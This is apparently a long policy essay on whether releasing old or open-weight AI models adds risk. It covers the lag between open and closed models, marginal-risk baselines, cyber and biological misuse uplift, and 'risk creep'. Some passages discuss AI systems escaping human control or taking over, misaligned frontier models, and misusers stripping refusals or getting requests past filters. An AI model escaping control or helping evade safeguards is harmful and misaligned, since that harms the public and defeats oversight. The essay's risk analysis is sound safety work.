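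Refusals can also hamper defenders, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Even if Delangue is right about the benefits of open models, assessing their risks still requires the right baseline.

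### What benchmark scores leave out

Wallace and colleagues treated test scores as the sole determinant of how much a model adds to risk, which they list as a limitation of their study. Two models with the same score can differ in how much they cost to run, how much skill they require, whether anyone can monitor the user, and whether the developer can withdraw access.

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), so its weights take up about 744 GB at one byte per parameter. Grok 2 needs a little over 320 GB. Some people may therefore be able to run Grok 2 but not GLM-5.2, which is nearly two years newer and presumably far more capable. For them, GLM-5.2 is not really available as a private tool.

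They could rent it from Z.ai, which charges $1.40 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $4.40 per million of output. But Z.ai can apply its own safeguards to that service. Running the model on machines rented from a cloud provider avoids Z.ai, but it costs more and takes some technical work.

Running costs also affect how many attempts a misuser can afford. The Decoder reports that on cyber tasks both models solved reliably in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. For the price of one task on the closed model, an attacker could run the open one about 44 times. A modest model with low running costs can therefore be more useful to a misuser than one would expect from its score, at least where failed attempts do no damage and go unnoticed.

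OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about helping novices, whereas the attacker in the gpt-oss study has millions of dollars and knows how to train models. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so their scores are an upper bound for novices working alone. But one skilled person can modify a model and upload it, as people have done with gpt-oss, and then anyone else can download it.

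Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that before testing, developers should describe the people they imagine misusing the model by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These attributes also determine the best option a person can obtain, so one release can have several correct baselines. If the older model in the invented example runs on a home computer and the best open model doesn't, people with different hardware could have different baselines.

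| Misuser | Best option before the release | Usefulness | What the older model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has only a home computer and little skill | The guarded closed service | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Can run large models | The best open model | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Gets nine tenths of requests past the safeguards | The closed service | 0.72 | Nothing |

If 60% of misusers are in the first row, 30% in the second and 10% in the third, the release adds about 0.29 on average, nearly three times the figure for someone who can already run the best open model. A developer who considered only well-equipped attackers would miss most of the effect. But the people in the first row may be the least able to turn good instructions into a working weapon, so the developer shouldn't rely on the average alone.

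Privacy can matter more than price. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests of a copy that Irregular hosted itself, including vulnerability research on real targets. A criminal could host a copy in the same way and work without Z.ai knowing. The closed service is no use to a misuser determined to avoid monitoring, even if its filters are easy to get past. If that person also has only a home computer, the best remaining option is ordinary tools at 0.1, and the older model adds 0.5. For the few people in this position, the baseline is therefore close to a world without modern AI.

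Closed alternatives can also get weaker after a developer has relied on them to justify a release. Suppose a company releases the older model, worth 0.6 to a misuser, because a closed service that lets through nine tenths of harmful requests is already worth 0.72. The release gives the misuser nothing extra that day. A month later the service's owner repairs its safeguards, which then let through only a fifth. The misuser can still use the older model at 0.6, but would have had to fall back on the best existing open model at 0.5 if the company had not released it. A developer comparing an old model with a poorly guarded closed service should therefore assume that the service's owner will repair the safeguards.

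## How long the lag is and what the delay achieves

An old model is redundant in general ability only if it trails the closed frontier by more than the best open model does. A developer therefore needs to know both lags before calling its old model redundant, and a figure such as "open models are four months behind" gives only one of them. If open models are six months behind and a company publishes a model that is four months behind, it moves the open frontier forward by two months.

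A model's lag also differs from its age, because lag begins only once a better model exists. A model that launches in second place is already behind on its first day. The scores below are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Each row pairs a closed model with an open model that overtook it.

| Closed model | Launch | Score | Open model that passed it | Time after launch |
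|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.4 | Qwen3-235B, July 2025 (145.8) | 2 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.3 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 (148.2) | 9 months |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 (148.2) | Nearly 7 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 (151.6) | 8½ months |

All of these margins are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the times are approximate. GPT-5 was more than eight months old when Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, passed it. But GPT-5 had trailed the closed frontier for only about five months, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it in November 2025. Claude Opus 4 was passed after two months because it never led the index, as o3, released a month before it, had scored higher.

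A company that opens its models at a fixed age can't be sure that other open models will already be as capable. If xAI had opened Grok 4 after six months, in January 2026, it would have scored about one point above DeepSeek-V3.2, then one of the strongest open models. That difference is too small to mean much, but it shows that a six-month rule leaves little margin.

### How far behind open models are in general

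Open models used to trail by more. One estimate given to NTIA in 2024 put the lag at a year and a half. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses the WeirdML benchmark and finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which they did with Meta's Llama 3 405B. They were faster to follow the next big step, reasoning models. OpenAI introduced these with o1-preview in September 2024, and the first really capable open one, DeepSeek-R1, appeared four months later, although it did not fully catch up.

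The best-documented recent figure is Epoch's average lag of four months for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch's researchers took the open model with the highest score and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every score. An open model counted as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

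That standard is lenient, since a model could lose 95% of the comparisons and still count as having caught up. When the researchers required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Six months is the safer figure for judging whether an old model is redundant.

The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched eight and a half months apart. At that pace, open models would need about eight more months to match the best closed models of the time. The four-month figure instead measures how long ago closed models were at the level open models have now.

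Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for public ones, and closed companies don't always release their best models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives an example of the first: GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a public set of school mathematics problems, against 97.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, but 41.7% against 60.7% on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language. PortBench is also harder, so familiarity with the public test doesn't explain the whole difference. CAISI rates GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2 overall, which puts it about six months behind.

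In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at three months and about 7 points. The move from three months to four doesn't prove that open models are falling further behind, because the earlier average covered almost three years. The point gaps aren't comparable either, because Epoch described 7 points in 2025 as similar to the distance between o3 and GPT-5, but its 2026 table puts those models under 3 points apart.

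Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), updated in September, arrives at about 4.4 months by another method. It uses data from METR, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

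Mozilla also estimates that open models double faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would make up the difference in about eleven months:

0.8 doublings ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5 doublings a month) ≈ 10.7 months

That would mean no lag by the summer of 2027. The forecast is uncertain because a small error in either doubling time would change the date a lot, and Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction of METR's.

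Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The advocacy doesn't seem to have distorted the result much, since it is close to Epoch's. A bigger limitation is that the four-month figure applies to models running on a provider's servers. On the general index that Mozilla uses for hardware comparisons, the best open model that fits on a single server is 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor is 23 points below. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes. People who can only use a home computer are therefore further behind, by up to a year according to a 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

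In the newest measurement, dated 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each major open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. A comparison test should use Kimi, since criminals are unlikely to care where a model comes from.

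Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The other 29 days are the time since then. A single model's lag grows by a day every day, but the lag of open models as a group shrinks suddenly when somebody publishes a better one. A developer who quotes a lag from a report written three months earlier could therefore give a figure that is too high or too low.

By the same method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. The Llama figure seems inconsistent with WeirdML, where a model from that family only matched GPT-4, which was by then more than a year old, though each result may be accurate for its own test. Estimates for Kimi K3 also differ. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged it at least four months behind and guessed six, because he expected it to do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

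A gap can also sound smaller in months than in points. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that the model is 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis' separate Intelligence Index.

### How far behind open models are at hacking

The general lag is weak evidence of the lag in any one dangerous skill. Cybersecurity is the only dangerous field in which several groups have measured the lag separately. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

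The first of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering. Eighteen were suitable for someone technical with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

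The second kind was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's main example, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

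AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has few of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked security skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The ranges also have no active defenders. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to draw out their full ability. It warns against applying the result outside cybersecurity.

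AISI also declined to predict that open models would soon repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Later tests suggest this caution was wise. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results of NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which came out later that month. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. The leading American models averaged 76.2% with their system-level safeguards off. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the American models.

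But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A model that is far behind the frontier on average can still take over a small, badly defended network if somebody gives it a way in and lets it try repeatedly.

By October the leading open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 160 on a cyber version of Epoch's index. That was above GPT-5.4's 157 in March but still slightly below the 162 and 165 that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had scored in April. The leading closed models had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart put the lag at six to seven months, as does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch's own page on the result. Epoch AI built the index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model constructs exploits, and some models' scores come from only a few of them.

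Another study compared models by how long human experts take to do the hacking tasks the models can complete. It put the open model GLM-5 at 5.7 months behind the frontier. Clark summarised the study in his newsletter, and a copy survives on 4o4-ai.

| Measured by | Period or date | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |
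| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

A developer can reasonably assume a lag of three to seven months. CAISI found that open models lag less at hacking than in general, while Epoch's two indexes suggest they lag more. The table has no row for biology, where a fixed limit matters most.

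### A constant lag and a fixed threshold

Suppose open models always stay six months behind. If closed models first become able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon in January 2027, open models will be able to do it in July 2027. In general, if *L* is the lag:

date open models cross a threshold = date closed models cross it + *L*

A longer lag delays open models from reaching the threshold, but no constant lag prevents it. They would stay below the threshold only if closed frontier models stopped improving before they reached it, or if every capable developer of open models chose to stop publishing at that point. A fixed limit requires the second condition.

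A policy of publishing only models that are some number of months behind the frontier can therefore delay a particular danger from reaching the public, but can't prevent it. xAI's policy of opening superseded models doesn't fix the length of the delay, since it depends on when the company thinks the next Grok is mature.

When progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of months also means a larger difference in ability. Mowshowitz writes that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier open models, "but the months are denser now". If the length of task that models can handle doubles every eight months, a four-month lag means closed models can do tasks 1.4 times as long as open models can. If it doubles every four months, they can do tasks twice as long. In both cases, everyone else has the same four months to prepare for what comes next.

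### GPT-5 in September 2026

GPT-5 shows how an old model can pass one test and fail the other. OpenAI launched it in August 2025, so by September 2026 it was thirteen months old and had trailed the closed frontier for about ten months. Open models trailed by roughly three to six months. GPT-5 scores 150.0 on Epoch's index (confidence interval 146.4 to 157.6). Kimi K2.6 had scored 151.6 in the spring (148.4 to 159.3).

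Those intervals overlap so much that Epoch's scores alone can't show that Kimi K2.6 is better. But stronger open models followed. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which scores 153.7 on Epoch's index. Kimi K3 came out a few weeks later. By 1 September, according to Mozilla, the best open model was 5 points behind the closed leader. If OpenAI had published GPT-5 that month, the release would very probably have added nothing to the general ability of open models.

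At launch, however, OpenAI had treated GPT-5's reasoning version as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. Because of the 2021 baseline, later open models can't lower the rating. If OpenAI still holds that view, GPT-5 fails the fixed-limit test. New tests might show that the precaution was unnecessary, in which case GPT-5 would pass.

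It is also uncertain whether GPT-5 passes the comparison test for biology, because a general index doesn't measure biological skill. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports, for example, that Kimi K3 scored close to the leading Western models on popular benchmarks but was well behind them in cyber and mathematical abilities. A developer who relied on the general score would have thought that Kimi K3 already matched old closed models at hacking, when some of them were still better.

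CAISI's biology questions test whether a model complies and how detailed its answers are, but not whether the answers are correct, so a detailed but useless protocol would score highly. More relevantly, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 on biology tasks. This suggests that GLM-5.2 had probably passed GPT-5, which is eight months older than GPT-5.5. However, this is only one evaluation, and its tasks may not resemble those OpenAI used.

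If an open model does equal GPT-5 in biology, that model would also be at a level that OpenAI thought it prudent to treat as High. By this reasoning, GPT-5 would be safe to publish only because an equally worrying model is already public.

### What people can do with the delay

A delay is useful if people act during it. In 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. She thought that trying to stop dangerous capabilities from ever spreading was unrealistic and would need intrusive controls, and that governments and companies should use the buffer to strengthen society's defences.

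A 2023 paper on computing efficiency by Pilz, Heim and Brown explains why such a buffer exists. As training methods improve, a given ability gets cheaper to develop, so more developers can afford it. But the developers with the most computing power use the same improvements to reach new abilities first. They are therefore likely to discover a dangerous ability before most others can reproduce it, and can warn people who need to prepare.

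AISI makes much the same point about its cyber results, describing the gap as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses in their systems and fix them before attackers have equally good open models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to use the time this way.

Whether the time is sufficient depends on the defence:

time needed to build the defence ≤ buffer + any advance warning

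The delay works well for software, because a company can often write and distribute a fix within weeks. A buffer of four to seven months therefore allows several rounds of finding and fixing flaws. Vaccines take much longer. If developing, manufacturing and giving a vaccine takes three years and the buffer is six months, the work has to start two and a half years before closed models acquire the dangerous ability. No one is likely to have such an early and specific warning, and a vaccine against one virus may be useless against another that an attacker chooses instead.

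The contrast is less clear in practice. In October 2026 Epoch published an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for Firefox that were already public, because the browser's source code is open, but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. A buffer of months doesn't help much here, because the fix itself reveals the flaw, and each new fix gives attackers another chance to strike before users receive the update. Browser makers would have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and hospitals with old equipment may never install the fix.

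Some defences against biological threats, such as screening DNA orders, don't take years. The screening technology already exists, so the time needed depends mainly on whether governments require it and suppliers comply. A determined government could do this in six months, but an ordinary legislative process would take longer, which is a reason to start before the buffer period begins.

Publishing an old model shortens defenders' buffer only if the model is ahead of the best open model at the dangerous skill in question. Suppose closed models acquire a dangerous hacking skill in January and open models acquire it seven months later, in August. If a company publishes its January model in July, defenders lose one month. If it waits until August, they lose nothing, because open models have the skill by then, and waiting until December achieves no more.

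The August date in that example depends on some developer publishing an equally capable open model. If every developer with such a model waited, the buffer would last longer. A single company can't arrange that, but a law or an industry agreement might.

Semafor's July 2026 opinion piece *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* uses the lag to argue for a moderate position. It says that the open Chinese models of the time did not seem able to do much damage, that a ban would be futile, and that people should start preparing for powerful models without safeguards. This is a sensible view of the lag, but it relies heavily on preparation that governments may not carry out. For example, The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covered certain closed frontier models but no open ones.

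### Whether openness favours defenders

The case for waiting assumes that wide access helps attackers more than defenders. The industry letter of July 2026 argues that it helps defenders more. The best evidence for this is that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend against an attack that month, when the commercial models it was using proved too restricted. According to The Decoder, fending off the attack took real effort as well as open models.

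The incident shows that an open model some months behind the frontier can still be useful against frontier attackers. It doesn't show that publication was the only remedy for restricted commercial models, because a closed provider could give verified defenders a less restricted version if it verified them before the emergency. The defender in this case was also a technology company with skilled staff and enough hardware to run a model of that size, and few hospitals or town councils could have done the same.

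Companies are also building open tools specifically for defence. Cisco has released Antares, a set of open models that search code for vulnerabilities. Attackers can use such a tool too, but it is a better example of what the letter describes than an old general-purpose model. If an old model is redundant, defenders gain little from it either.

Amodei's counterexample is biology. In Anthropic's July statement, he fears that capable models could quickly help people weaponise viruses with pandemic potential, using widely available materials, while defence would take several years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme. It produced authorised vaccines in less than a year, faster than his description suggests, but manufacturing and distributing enough of them for the world took much longer, and the virus killed millions of people in the meantime.

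The two sides are partly talking about different fields. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use nearly the same skill, since both look for flaws, and defenders can remove a flaw permanently by fixing it. In biology, a model that helps design a pathogen doesn't give anyone immunity to it, and defenders have to protect a whole population while an attacker needs to succeed only once. So the letter's claim is plausible for well-maintained software, doubtful for neglected systems, and weakest for pathogens. A general policy of opening old models would apply the argument for well-maintained software to all three.

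The tests Amodei proposes can show how much a model helps with a task. But the balance between attack and defence also depends on how fast people install updates, screen orders and produce vaccines, which no test of the model can measure.

### Alexander's argument about stronger closed models

A lag might also protect against AI systems escaping human control. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that open models add little to this danger as long as closed models stay ahead, and he estimates that the best closed models lead by about six months. If companies learn to make closed models reliably follow human intentions and an open model turns out to be dangerous, the closed models would already have been at least that capable for about six months. They could warn people and help plan a response. They would also still be stronger than the dangerous model,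 so Alexander expects the defence to have the advantage.

This argument depends on the lag between the released model and the closed frontier, not on whether a better open model already exists. A company could publish the strongest open model without weakening the protection if much stronger, well-behaved closed models were already in use. Alexander's reasoning therefore supports releasing old models in more cases than the comparison test does, at least for takeover risk.

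He says he objected in 2016 to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he and others then imagined AI as an algorithm that could leak and let anyone match a leading laboratory. Training now takes enormous computing power, so people who download a model can use it but can't readily build its successor. This is a good reason to think the leaders will stay ahead, though Alexander overstates how steady their lead has been. The leads measured above range from more than a year in the time of GPT-4 to about three months in December 2026.

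The more serious weakness is the premise that the closed models are trustworthy. Alexander grants that nobody knows how to align AI, and the attack on Hugging Face came from closed models. If the strongest systems are also misaligned, a six-month lead makes their misalignment more dangerous. He answers that open models wouldn't be the main problem in this case, because the closed ones would threaten a takeover first. This is a fair comparison, but it gives no reason to expect safety.

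Alexander finds deliberate misuse more troubling, but he still would not campaign for restrictions in advance, because he expects governments to react strongly after a first, smaller disaster. Criminals with open models might cause billions of dollars of damage, but he thinks governments would then act long before the internet became unusable. He notes that the median number of deaths in listed bioterrorist attacks by non-state groups is zero. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack is likely to kill few people and prompt a ban.

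He acknowledges the strongest objection, which is that bioterrorism is rare and AI is improving quickly. There may be no attempts while models are only slightly helpful, so the first warning could be a catastrophe. He thinks it more likely that attacks will become more frequent as they become deadlier.

Open weights add a difficulty that Alexander doesn't address. A ban on new releases can't recall models that people have already downloaded. Suppose the first small attack happens in January and a government takes a year to impose a ban. With a six-month lag, open models would by then have reached the level that closed models had in July, six months after the attack, and everyone who wanted a copy would have one. His approach works if models at that July level are still only slightly dangerous, which the lag alone can't guarantee.

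## Whether small increases in risk add up

Suppose ten companies publish open models one after another, and each release makes a grave attack 3% more likely than it was before. A company that tolerates increases of up to 5% would approve all ten. Together they raise the risk by about a third:

1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34

If the chance of an attack started at 2% a year, it is now about 2.7%. After 24 releases it will have doubled to 4%, even if every company passes its own test.

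The main objection to judging a release by what it adds is that small increases in risk add up. This applies to fewer old models than one might expect, because models that add no risk leave the total unchanged, however many are released. The total rises when releases add small risks that companies dismiss or fail to notice. With margins of error like those in OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, a company could honestly call a model comparable to its rivals when it was three points better. A company could therefore release an old closed model slightly ahead of the best open one without noticing the difference.

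A small increase in capability matters more when models are already near a dangerous level of skill. Zhang notes that on a test of tacit biological knowledge and troubleshooting that OpenAI used for gpt-oss, the best models scored within five percentage points of the estimated level of human experts. Two releases, each only slightly better than the last, could close a gap of that size.

Risk need not accumulate if defences improve at the same pace. If better DNA screening or faster software updates cut the risk by 3% for every release that raises it by 3%, the total hardly changes, since 1.03 × 0.97 ≈ 0.999. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* accepts that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low while models improve. But nothing ensures that defences keep pace, and a company that looks only at the small increase from its own release won't notice if they fall behind.

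### How a moving baseline hides the total

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper by Alaga and Chen, examines what happens when companies shift to a post-AI baseline. Each release that increases the risk then raises the baseline for the next. In the example, the two baselines give these figures:

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting level |
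|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3% | 3% |
| 4th | 3% | 13% |
| 7th | 3% | 23% |
| 10th | 3% | 34% |

Someone who sees only the middle column can't tell the tenth release from the first. Alaga and Chen warn that each model may look safe while their combined risk becomes unacceptable. Companies don't consistently specify their baseline, so a reader told that a model adds "little" risk may not know which column the company means.

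One company can use both a fixed baseline and a comparison with rivals. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, reported in 2025 that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to measure a model's risk before safeguards, but could take rivals into account when deciding how strong the safeguards had to be. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that some developers compare a model with human performance or with their own previous model.

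Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind a model's risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last recommendation is much harder to follow with open weights, because a company would have to stop publishing them before the combined risk reached that level.

The Frontier Model Forum calls the gradual increase "risk creep". Its warning is somewhat more credible because it comes from the companies that make these comparisons. The forum also raises objections to a fixed baseline, which could hold back a careful developer while others continue with weaker safeguards, and would be hard to sustain without shared standards. A fixed baseline also doesn't account for changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. For instance, if laboratory equipment became cheaper and easier to use,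 novices would do better than in 2021 even without a model.

As a possible compromise, the forum suggests that developers keep their safety standards at least as strict as those of the current ecosystem and share enough information for others to check. A company that kept this promise would not lower the standard itself. But if another developer lowered it, the promise would require less of everyone, so it offers little protection against a gradual rise in risk.

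*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new language model with other available ones can be useful, but rejects making an open release depend on a comparison with the developer's previous open release, which it calls a "slippery slope". It also warns that using existing models as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially. Growth would be exponential only if every release raised risk by the same percentage, but adding the same absolute amount each time would be almost as worrying. Ten releases that each raised risk by 3% would increase it by 34% in total, compared with 30% if each added 3% of the original risk.

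### What a company has to know about its rival

Williams and colleagues, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure. They object to using a competitor's model as the baseline. Before a company lowers its safeguards because a rival's are weaker, they argue, it has to establish three things:

1. The rival's model has passed the relevant capability threshold.
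2. The rival lacks equivalent safeguards.
3. Lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

Companies find it hard to judge even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and judging a rival's is harder. What a rival publishes about its model may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on tests that don't allow a comparison. The rival may also keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't always infer them from the model's behaviour. A company that overrates a rival's model or underrates the rival's safeguards will be too quick to relax its own safeguards, and competition gives it a motive to make both mistakes. Williams and colleagues found that the companies' frameworks don't explain how they would establish these facts or handle these difficulties.

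A rival's model is easier to assess when it is open, because the developer can test it and can assume that a determined misuser will remove its refusals. A developer who defends releasing an old model by pointing to an open alternative therefore has a stronger case than one who relaxes the filters on a closed service because a rival's filters seem weak. The effect on total risk is still hard to judge. Williams and colleagues say the total risk of misuse stays the same only if misusers know about the rival's dangerous model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

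They doubt that misusers always know which model is most dangerous. Heron and Kite, the invented models used earlier, show why this matters. Novices complete 10% of a set of laboratory tasks with ordinary tools, 30% with Heron, the retired closed model, and 40% with Kite, the open one. Suppose that only 30 of 100 would-be misusers know Kite can help them and the rest use ordinary tools. On average they complete

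0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19% of the tasks.

The company now publishes Heron to wide publicity, and 60 of the other 70 misusers download it. The average becomes

0.3 × 40% + 0.6 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 31%.

Heron adds 12 points even though Kite, a better model, was already public. The effect would shrink as more people learned about Kite, and those who had never heard of it may be the least able to finish a weapon. But an old model from a famous company will attract more attention than most models.

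Williams and colleagues think switching between models is probably easy in most cases. A relevant exception is moving from a closed model to an open one, which takes hardware or technical skill. Someone who already knows how to misuse an old closed model may also prefer its published version to an unfamiliar model.

They think two models together are probably more useful than one. Suppose a harmful project has two stages. One model gives the user a 90% chance of completing the first stage and a 20% chance of completing the second, and another model gives the reverse. With either model alone, the user succeeds 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of the time. With both, the user can choose the better model at each stage and succeed 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The second model would look redundant in a test that compared only overall scores. Real models probably share more weaknesses than these two do, since developers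 train them in similar ways, but equal scores still don't prove that a release adds nothing.

### Harms that grow with use

A terrorist may need only one capable model, so releasing a second may add little risk of terrorism. But the number of accidents depends on how many people use the models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bad medical advice from a chatbot seriously injures one user in 100,000 each year. A model with 5 million users would then injure 50 people a year. If another company publishes an equally risky model and it attracts 3 million people who weren't using the first, it would injure 30 more. Comparing the two models would show no difference in risk per user and miss these additional injuries.

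If those 3 million people had switched from the first model, the total would have stayed at 50. Williams and colleagues argue that accident risk stays the same only if total exposure doesn't grow. Publishing GPT-4o could well increase exposure, because the people who petitioned for it didn't see other models as substitutes. The researchers think structural risks, which arise from how AI changes institutions and incentives, might also grow with the number of deployments.

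They are more worried about autonomy risks, such as a model escaping human control. If each of two models has a 1% chance of causing such an event and the chances are independent, the combined chance is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. With ten such models it is 9.6%. The combined chance could be lower, because models with the same flaws might fail in the same circumstances, or higher, because escaped models might amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code.

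Tse and colleagues' framework does not examine loss of control in detail, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does. This is compatible with the concern about the number of risky models, since they compare two ways of releasing a model, while Williams and colleagues compare adding one risky model with adding none. The second comparison is the relevant one for a model that its developer has already switched off, because a stored model cannot advise anyone or escape, and publishing it brings back both risks.

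### The race to the bottom and the slow rise

Williams and colleagues think safety standards could erode in two ways even if companies assessed their rivals perfectly. In a race to the bottom, one company abandons a precaution and the others quickly follow to avoid losing business. In a "boiling frog" process, many companies relax their safeguards slightly, each reasonably arguing that its own contribution to risk is small, and nobody notices how far the total has risen.

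OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to is a sensible defence against a race to weaken safeguards. If every company kept such a promise, none could let its safeguards fall below those of the least protective company. But the promise does not limit how much more capable models can become while safeguards stay the same.

The slow rise in risk is harder to notice because there may be no event to investigate. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, which people can picture and discuss, with harm that builds up through many separate uses and decisions, and adds that these accumulated effects may contribute to a later catastrophe. A slow rise is a problem for Alexander's hope that a first, smaller disaster will prompt governments to act. If the chance of an attack climbs from 2% a year to 2.7%, most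 years will still pass without one, and governments will have nothing to react to.

### Transport, virus laboratories and asbestos

European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones. Under a principle called GAMAB, short for a French phrase meaning "globally at least as good", a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The principle allows no increase in risk, however small, so a long series of approvals can't make travel steadily more dangerous. It also takes the state of the art as its baseline, whereas AI companies' clauses allow comparison with a rival that has weak safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

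The comparison with transport is imperfect because a new railway often replaces an old one, while a new open model is added to those already available. If two equally safe railways together carried twice as many passengers as one, they would have twice as many accidents.

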